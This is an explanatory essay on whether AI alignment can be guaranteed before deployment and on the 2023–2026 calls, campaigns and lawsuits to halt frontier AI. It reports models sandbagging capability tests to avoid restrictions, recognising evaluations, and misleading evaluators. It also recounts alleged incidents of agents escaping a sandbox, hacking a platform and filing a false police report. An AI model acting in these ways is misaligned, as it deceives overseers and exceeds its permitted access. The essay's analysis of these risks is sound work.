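# From unattainable alignment guarantees to calls for halting frontier AI development

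## What is a prior guarantee of alignment, and why would anyone demand one?

Developers have a prior guarantee of alignment if, before they run an AI system, they can prove that it will not cause a catastrophe, or can show that the probability of one is close to zero. Some researchers and campaigners argue that any AI system powerful enough to escape human correction needs such a guarantee, that nobody can produce one in time, and that development of the most advanced AI should therefore stop. Others accept the danger but would settle for weaker evidence of safety, and still others doubt the danger.

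Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Developers train these systems rather than writing them line by line. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a mathematical structure, and months of training adjust the numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can work out how the system will behave by reading the finished weights, the way a programmer could by reading ordinary software. Some company executives openly plan to use this process to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

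Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Training can fail to achieve this without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent would have passed any test that left the coin in its original place.

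Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*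 found such scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends watching for the abilities that would make them possible. A low probability doesn't remove the demand for a guarantee, because that demand rests largely on the belief that nobody could reverse the outcome.

### The first critical try

Engineers normally get to try again after a failure, even a disastrous one, because there are still engineers left to learn from it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

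Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, argues that this way of learning fails for systems able to take control. Most later debate refers to his statement of the point in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system able to take control in conditions where they could not undo its failure. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but once the powerful system is running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Yudkowsky does not think the problem is unsolvable in principle. He writes that, with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

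*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) places the first critical try at the earliest point when AI could disempower humanity if it tried. After that point, people can no longer rely on the system being too weak to harm them in this way. They are safe only if it does not choose to use its strength, and they may not know that they have passed the point. Carlsmith thinks the world could avoid some versions of the problem, because no single AI system need ever be able to take over if other people, institutions and defensive technologies stay strong enough. He is less hopeful about groups of AI systems, since people may come to depend on some of them to restrain the others, and the whole group might then be able to coordinate.

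The 2022 essay argues, for several reasons, that testing weaker systems can't establish whether a more powerful one will be aligned. Developers have to observe bad behaviour to train it out, so they must train at a level of capability where bad behaviour is survivable. The resulting alignment then has to hold in conditions that the system never met in training. Some problems may also not appear at the safe level. A weak system has no realistic way to replace its operators, so nobody can observe whether it would do so if it could. And a system capable of deceiving its developers could behave well because they are watching. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares such testing to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

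Some evidence supports the worry that models may behave differently when they are being watched. Leading models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. These are laboratory results, and the Report considers the evidence too limited to say how such behaviour will scale.

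The rest of the case relies on analogy. Yudkowsky recounts the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in weightlessness, a condition that ground tests had not faithfully reproduced. NASA knew the relevant physics extremely well. An earlier probe, the Viking 1 lander, could receive software repairs by radio, but in 1982 one repair accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, permanently cutting the link. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. These cases show that competent people with good theories can still be badly surprised by how a real system behaves, but they cannot establish how large the gap will be between a weaker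 AI system and a stronger one.

Critics contest that gap. Comments under the *Irretrievability* post quote several of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects to learn a lot from experiments and ordinary trial and error before any critical try. Sam Marks, also an alignment researcher, notes that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and study it. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as an example of how people sometimes get complex things right the first time by practising in settings that are similar enough but less dangerous. Kraus sees no convincing reason to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be a point of no return. If capability rises smoothly, each generation might help make the next one safe.

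Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that experiments teach something, but he doubts that they teach enough. So the two sides disagree about how much of what developers learn from weak systems stays true of strong ones, which nobody has measured.

A company can release most products, watch for problems and fix them, and a clean record so far is a decent reason to carry on. But even a moderate who thinks the share is fairly high should accept that a clean record is worth much less when the first serious accident may be the last, and that running such a system has to be justified before anyone runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already must. How strong the demonstration should be is a separate question. Yudkowsky explicitly does not ask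 for provable alignment and would accept a risk that most regulators would find shocking.

### A ladder of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in safety, whether strong or weak. The support for it ranges from tests that found no problem, the weakest kind, to mathematical proof, the strongest.

**Mathematical proof.** In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car whose controller obeys certain rules will never hit the other car in its lane, however long the trip. Their toy example shows how a finite proof can cover an endless drive. A car at position *p* must keep *p* above zero. It chooses a velocity *v* at least once every *T* seconds, and it may choose only a velocity for which *p* + *Tv* is above zero. Its position is therefore still above zero when it next chooses, and the same reasoning applies to every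 later choice. The full proof uses this reasoning with braking distances and reaction times, and assumes worst-case behavior by the other driver.

A trained neural network was then tested and did not keep to the rules. The search exposed unsafe behaviour, including 538 crashes in the default simulation, and an improved network also failed. In the simulator's original set-up, the "brake" command could make the car speed up. The proof was sound for the written specification but did not apply to that simulator.

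Every proof about the physical world has this weakness, because it holds only relative to a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each of a million steps, that lower bound is only about 37 percent.

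**A quantified bound on risk** is a claim that the probability of failure lies below a stated figure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and size of harm beyond which an activity may not go ahead. A statistical tool then estimates whether the system stays under that threshold. The tool feeds a neural network many slightly altered copies of an input and records the network's confidence in a wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to those scores and uses it to calculate how often an alteration would cause an error. Averaging over many inputs gives a failure rate with a margin of error.

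Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automated braking system. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Unlike exact proof, which becomes intractable for networks beyond a few thousand neurons, the method can handle large networks without access to their internal workings. But the bound holds only if the curve fits well and the sampled inputs resemble real ones, and it does not cover deliberate attacks. Sampling would also fail to detect a system that behaved differently once it had a chance to take control.

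Engineers use the term **safety case** for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a published template for arguing that a frontier AI model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. A safety case may contain proofs or numbers, but it also takes human judgement to combine them into one argument.

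**Expert consensus.** The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (October 2025) opposes developing superintelligence before the public strongly supports it and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control. Consensus is an unusual standard because it is only as reliable as whatever persuaded the experts. They might all agree because they had checked a proof, or because nothing had gone wrong yet.

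OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Testing can support an estimate of the failure rate when conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, they reason, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have about a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. It would take roughly three million miles without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per million. And if other drivers start to behave differently around the car, the earlier results become much less informative.

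Only the top of this ladder counts here as a guarantee, meaning a proof or a sound quantified bound that is available beforehand and comes close to certainty. A bound of one catastrophe in a hundred is useful but too weak to qualify. Safety cases, expert consensus and clean test results can provide assurance, sometimes a good deal of it, but they are not guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a similar line. On their scale of verification methods from 0 to 10, ordinary testing and automated attacks sit in the lower half, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where it is possible to tell, after a finite run of the verifier, how much remains unchecked.

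### Halt, pause and pacing

People who think the evidence falls short often disagree about what to do next, and public debate tends to confuse their proposals. A halt stops advances in frontier AI capability with no fixed end date and is lifted only if stated conditions are met. A pause is a stop meant to be temporary, usually with a fixed or expected length. Pacing deliberately slows capability progress without stopping it, for example by capping how much computing power developers may add each year.

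The 2023 open letter on AI asked for a six-month pause, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*. A signatory of the 2025 statement stressed in Asia Times that the new text called for a ban, not another temporary pause. The ban would work as a halt that lasts until certain conditions are met, though it covers only superintelligence and would leave other frontier work alone. Only a halt makes further progress wait for the evidence that a guarantee requires, because a six-month pause ends whether or not the evidence has arrived, and pacing lets more capable systems keep arriving without it.

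If developers cannot reach the required level of assurance before they build systems that need it, they have to either stop the work or relax the requirement.

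## How does a missing guarantee become an argument for stopping?

A developer that cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe has a reason not to build it. Concluding that governments should stop everyone from building it requires further argument. People who call for a halt often treat these two conclusions as one, so it helps to write the argument out. Here, S is whatever standard of safety the speaker considers necessary, such as a proof, a numerical threshold or agreement among experts.

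1. Nobody should build an AI system powerful enough to escape human correction until it meets S.
2. Developers will be able to build such a system before anyone can meet S.
3. Developers will not hold back unaided.
4. A halt can hold, and it is not worse than building.

Premises 1 and 2 support only the instruction "do not build", which applies to anyone able to build. If every company followed it, governments would not need to act. The case for public action therefore also needs premise 3, that companies won't follow the instruction unless someone makes them.

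Even if the first three premises are true, a halt could be a bad idea. A government might stop its most careful companies while careless ones abroad continue. Or a halt might collapse after ten years of improvements in computer chips, and someone could then go from today's systems to dangerous ones in a few months. The argument therefore also needs premise 4, which has to account for the benefits lost by waiting too, including any medicines that more capable AI would have helped to find.

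An engineer who quits a frontier company because the work is too dangerous needs only premises 1 and 2 to justify leaving. She may be right to leave even if she thinks a worldwide halt is hopeless. A company can accept premise 3 and still conclude that, since its rivals will build the system anyway, it should build it first and more carefully. It disagrees with the campaigners mainly about whether a halt could last.

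### Will developers hold back?

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from people inside the companies. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, because the world does not yet have them. They did not ask for a halt or an immediate slowdown.

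Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI has paused training its most capable models and will not resume until it has additional safeguards in place. The spokesperson said this after Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. So premise 3 is false if it means that no company will ever stop by itself. But OpenAI chose its own conditions for resuming, Florida was already asking a court to intervene, and nothing obliged OpenAI's competitors to pause. Premise 3 fails in the way that matters only if every developer able to build such a system waits until S is met.

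Companies that want to wait together also face a legal obstacle. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. If the users win, even willing companies may need a government's permission to coordinate, which makes the word "unaided" in premise 3 easier to defend.

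### A halt lasts as long as the gap between two dates

Suppose 2029 is the earliest year developers could build a system able to escape correction, and 2045 is the earliest year researchers could meet S. A halt would have to last 16 years, so a six-month pause starting in January 2029 would end more than 15 years too early. If researchers could meet S in 2028, premise 2 would be false and nobody would need a halt, however strict S was. If they could never meet it, the same argument would require a permanent ban.

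Nobody will know the first date in advance, so a cautious government would have to begin the halt early. If the halt began in 2027, it would last 18 years.

A halt could also change the second date. In 2029 the researchers in this example have 16 years of work left at their usual speed. If a halt brought money and talented people into safety research and doubled that speed, they would finish in 2037. If it kept them from studying the more advanced systems they needed to understand and halved their speed, they would finish in 2061. Advocates therefore have to explain how a halt would affect safety research as well as capabilities.

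The choice of S matters just as much. Two people might agree about every technical fact and expect a convincing body of test results by 2035 but a mathematical proof only by 2045. Both could call for a halt "until it is safe," but the one who would accept the test results is asking for six years and the one who insists on proof for 16.

### How MIRI came to call for a halt

MIRI came to this argument after losing hope in its own research, a history it set out in a January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 it concentrated on helping the wider field get started and on agent foundations, the basic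 theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it began pursuing more engineering-heavy research.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views.

By then its leaders firmly believed that nobody would solve alignment in time, but they did not yet put their main hope in a halt. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argued that people could not just decide not to build AGI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. He expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. An agreement among the most powerful developers would only postpone the deadline, unless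 both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He thought the way out was to align one system powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He was therefore close to accepting premises 1 to 3 but had very little hope for premise 4.

In 2023, MIRI became even less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum that year by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. MIRI made policy and communications higher priorities than research, and it has since drafted an international agreement for a halt.

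In the update, MIRI describes policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us", but considers every other plan it knows of even less likely to work. Someone who is nearly sure that building frontier AI will kill everyone can reasonably support a halt that will probably fail, since even a small chance of survival is better than none, but someone who puts the danger at 5 percent would need to be much more confident that the halt would hold before accepting its downsides. As a fallback, MIRI proposed an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later if governments decided they had to.

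MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities in a note attached to the update. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work on safety standards and the measurements behind them, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for major regulation within three years.

A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. They estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about whether others would succeed. Physicists of the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, and then special relativity arrived fairly suddenly. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from MIRI's disappointments. It does less to show that a breakthrough will come before the systems it is needed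 for, because a sudden discovery could as easily come in 2060 as in 2027.

MIRI's forecasts in 2023 allowed little time for slow progress. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers estimated when AI with broadly human-level abilities would arrive. The median was nine years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, raised by one estimate of 52. A commenter replying from MIRI's side said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time.

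MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. In the update, MIRI describes a future in which humanity never develops superintelligence as "an enormous tragedy", because it expects a safe transition to bring unprecedented prosperity. It wants the halt to continue until people's knowledge of the relevant phenomena, and their justified confidence in that knowledge, have changed drastically, and until people can keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI admits that regulators might struggle to tell when these conditions had been met.

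Soares and Yudkowsky go further than some of their colleagues. They think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human intelligence, for example by emulating brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On that view, meeting S has to wait for another technology that does not yet exist, so 2045 may be optimistic.

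### What the advocates would accept

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sets the strictest standard. In his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and its publicity, he argues that nobody should develop advanced AI without proof that people can control it. He does not expect such proof, because he thinks full control of a superintelligence is impossible.

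His earlier paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) explains why with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because it thinks the exercise would be beneficial. Explicit control is dangerous, and under delegated control the passenger is no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both complete safety and complete control.

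Yampolskiy also offers a short logical argument: a perfectly obedient machine that is told to disobey will fail to be perfectly obedient whatever it does. That is true, but a machine that ignored this one order could still shut down every time somebody asked it to. His wider argument, about how poorly people can predict, explain or check the behaviour of something much cleverer than they are, is more serious. It still leaves a gap, because enough control might be possible even if full control is not. If Yampolskiy is right, though, premise 2 is no longer a forecast about which date comes first, because the second date never comes, and a halt on superintelligence becomes a permanent ban. He would still allow narrow AI tools built for particular tasks.

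Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, also want proof, but they are far more hopeful about getting it. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that the only path to controllable AI with general human-level abilities is to build systems that provably satisfy requirements written by people. They expect AI to make this feasible soon by helping to find the proofs, an idea behind several research programmes. So they largely agree with Yampolskiy about premise 1 but almost completely disagree with him about premise 2. If they are right, a halt could be short, or even unnecessary.

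PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, has published a proposal that would allow companies to train general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 only once there was proof, and strong scientific consensus, that researchers had solved alignment. The group accepts that this may never happen, in which case it would never allow the training. Despite the group's name, its proposal is therefore a halt in the sense used here, and possibly a permanent one.

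The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, was less consistent. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard used in criminal trials, which is demanding but well short of proof. The signatories gave no reason to think six months would be enough to meet it. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought they were asking for too little.

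The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* dropped the fixed period and relied on its two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in. It now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, so even a flawless proof would not lift the prohibition if most people still did not want superintelligence. If scientists agreed in 2045 and the public in 2050, the halt in the earlier example would last 21 years. The Future of Life Institute published a US poll alongside the statement, in which 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as 95 percent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people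 can dislike the lack of rules for many reasons other than opposition to a race.

The scientific condition is looser than it sounds, because nobody has defined "broad" or said how to measure it. The signatories also describe the condition differently. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are both leading AI researchers. Bengio wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which comes close to a guarantee and also covers deliberate misuse. Russell says the statement is not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Adequate measures could fall far short of Bengio's standard. A large coalition can probably only form around wording that allows both readings, but its members might disagree if the evidence satisfied Russell and not Bengio.

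Yudkowsky, whose predictions are among the bleakest, does not demand "provable" alignment or certainty. In his MIRI essay, he says he would accept the use of a powerful system for a task that prevented others from building a deadly one, if the chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 percent. He thinks anyone who managed this could probably get the chance below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. In his view, nearly all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance that anyone survives.

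Yudkowsky would accept a 49 percent risk because he expects that otherwise somebody else's system will kill everyone. His position does not give a company permission to take that risk. If governments could reliably enforce a halt, there would be a third option and no reason to gamble with a billion lives. People can therefore set a stricter standard as the prospects of a halt improve.

### Whether the strictness matters depends on the estimated risk

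Someone who thinks the next generation of systems will almost certainly kill everyone can conclude that nobody should build it without holding a strict standard for acceptable risk, but someone who puts the risk at 3 percent needs one. The table shows what premises 1 and 2 would imply for each combination of three estimates of the chance of catastrophe and three limits on acceptable risk.

| Estimated risk | Accepts up to 50% | Accepts up to 5% | Accepts up to one in a million |
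|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Do not build | Do not build | Do not build |
| 25% | May build | Do not build | Do not build |
| 3% | May build | May build | Do not build |

A person in the top row would reach the same conclusion even if they raised the limit from 5 to 50 percent, but in the bottom row the conclusion depends entirely on the limit.

The middle row is close to a real estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). That figure covers AI's whole future rather than one system, and more outcomes than mass death, but it is well under the 50 percent risk that Yudkowsky would accept for a system that ended the danger from all the others. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree mainly about how large the risk is, and less about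 how much risk anyone should accept.

Critics therefore need different objections for different advocates. A common objection is that no technology comes with a proof of safety, and that cars and medicines would not exist if people had waited for one. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the risk is small but still demands proof. It doesn't address the argument of Yudkowsky, who never asked for a proof. To change his mind, a critic would have to show that the risk is much lower than he thinks, for example because alignment methods that work on weak systems keep working on strong ones. Yampolskiy demands proof but has also put the chance of doom above 99 percent in interviews. If that estimate is right, he could drop the demand for proof and his argument would hardly change.

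Everyone's estimates are weak because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate, so 95 percent and 3 percent are both judgements. Part of the appeal of demanding a proof is that people can agree on it without first agreeing on a number. But the demand stops safe systems along with unsafe ones, which is a serious drawback for someone who thinks most of them are safe.

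### The calls of 2026

In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. The text, which also appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but scientists would have to agree that developers "can" build it safely, where the 2025 statement used "will". The older wording is stricter, because a safe method might exist without every developer using it. The declaration also rules out systems designed to self-replicate, to improve themselves autonomously or to resist shutdown, and sets no condition for allowing them. Developers would need an independent review before building highly autonomous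 systems that are not obviously controllable.

Several states have since asked courts for something similar. On 14 October the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the cases are mainly about children's safety and misleading claims, but some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. A court order on these terms would put premise 1 into effect and place the burden of proof on the developer, but it would bind only OpenAI. The company had already objected to single-company restrictions in the Florida case, where its spokesperson asked for industry-wide policies.

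A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November goes much further. Four nonprofit groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair competition. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint, and another barring them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

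Most of the argument appears in the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The plaintiffs write that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm, do not fully understand their own systems, and know of no reliable method to control them. They add that no industry has a right to regulate itself when its products could kill everyone. The EconoTimes report describes another argument, that competition pushes the companies towards ever more capable AI. These claims correspond roughly to premises 1, 2 and 3.

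The evidence is of two kinds, the first being incidents that have already happened. According to the plaintiffs, hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI discovered this only days later. Other agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents show that the companies' controls can fail in practice, though people could still step in afterwards in all of them.

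The rest consists largely of the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's 25 percent risk estimate and Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs also quote a statement in Anthropic's filing for its share offering that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But an executive can believe that the risk is 25 percent and that it would be higher if somebody else built the system, so the quotations do not show whether stopping these companies would make people safer.

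The lawsuit is weakest here as a route to a halt, because a California court could bind only five groups of companies, and developers elsewhere, including those in China, could carry on. The suit could still matter if it pushed Congress or other governments to act, or if it gained time while the five remained well ahead. But the suit alone cannot satisfy premise 4 for long. It is also unclear when the requested orders would end. EconoTimes mentions no safety standard that would lift them, whereas the states demand demonstrated alignment.

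The plaintiffs also have to fit their case into existing law. Swenson explains that they argue the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, and that the nonprofits have had to divert resources to deal with the threat. A judge could accept all of this based on the hacking incidents, without considering whether anyone can align a superintelligence, and then order better security instead of a halt.

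The Team Human campaign tries to deal with the international problem directly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI. It relies on online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, and the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signatories to the pledge in Team Human's *#TeamHuman* call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers want governments to track the specialised chips used for frontier AI, and want the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together under a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They cite the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer as evidence that such cooperation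 is possible.

Team Human's main demand is pacing, which several AI companies now say they want too. But the organisers also support the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A supporter can consistently want both slower progress now and a complete stop before superintelligence. If governments granted only the slowdown, capability in the earlier example might arrive in 2035 instead of 2029, but S would still arrive in 2045, ten years too late.

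## Could guarantees arrive before the systems that need them?

Premise 2 holds only if dangerous capability comes before the required assurance. In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on the share of their research that AI now does, which make it harder to assume that dangerous capability is decades away. Progress towards a guarantee is much harder to measure.

### AI already does part of the research

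AI that helps build better AI could lead to a dangerous system sooner than past progress suggests. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the company has not reached this point, and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

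Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early in the year. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. The 26 percent figure is rough because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track this figure along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide up their computing power.

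OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents went from finishing 23 percent to 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in, and from 13 to 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, measured by how long the work would take a person. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, as The Rundown AI points out, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

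OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern still lacks much of a researcher's judgement. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and the staff OpenAI interviewed for its November figures complained about the agents' research taste. The staff credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has tested this judgement by stopping real research sessions at difficult points and asking Claude for the next step. The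 Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, about 80 percent by its own guess, according to a summary by Globaia. But METR could not run a controlled experiment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

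A doubled pace does not amount to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, with computing power as another limit. The futurist Naam is also sceptical about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. The four lead authors, who work at MIRI, think this automation could lead to superhuman AI within months or a few years.

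No one can count on seeing the date approach, either. The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, according to The Next Web. Yet METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An automated researcher might not be able to escape human correction. Still, on most of these forecasts, a guarantee that arrived in 2045 would come too late, though one that arrived in 2030 might not.

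### How a guaranteed safe system would work

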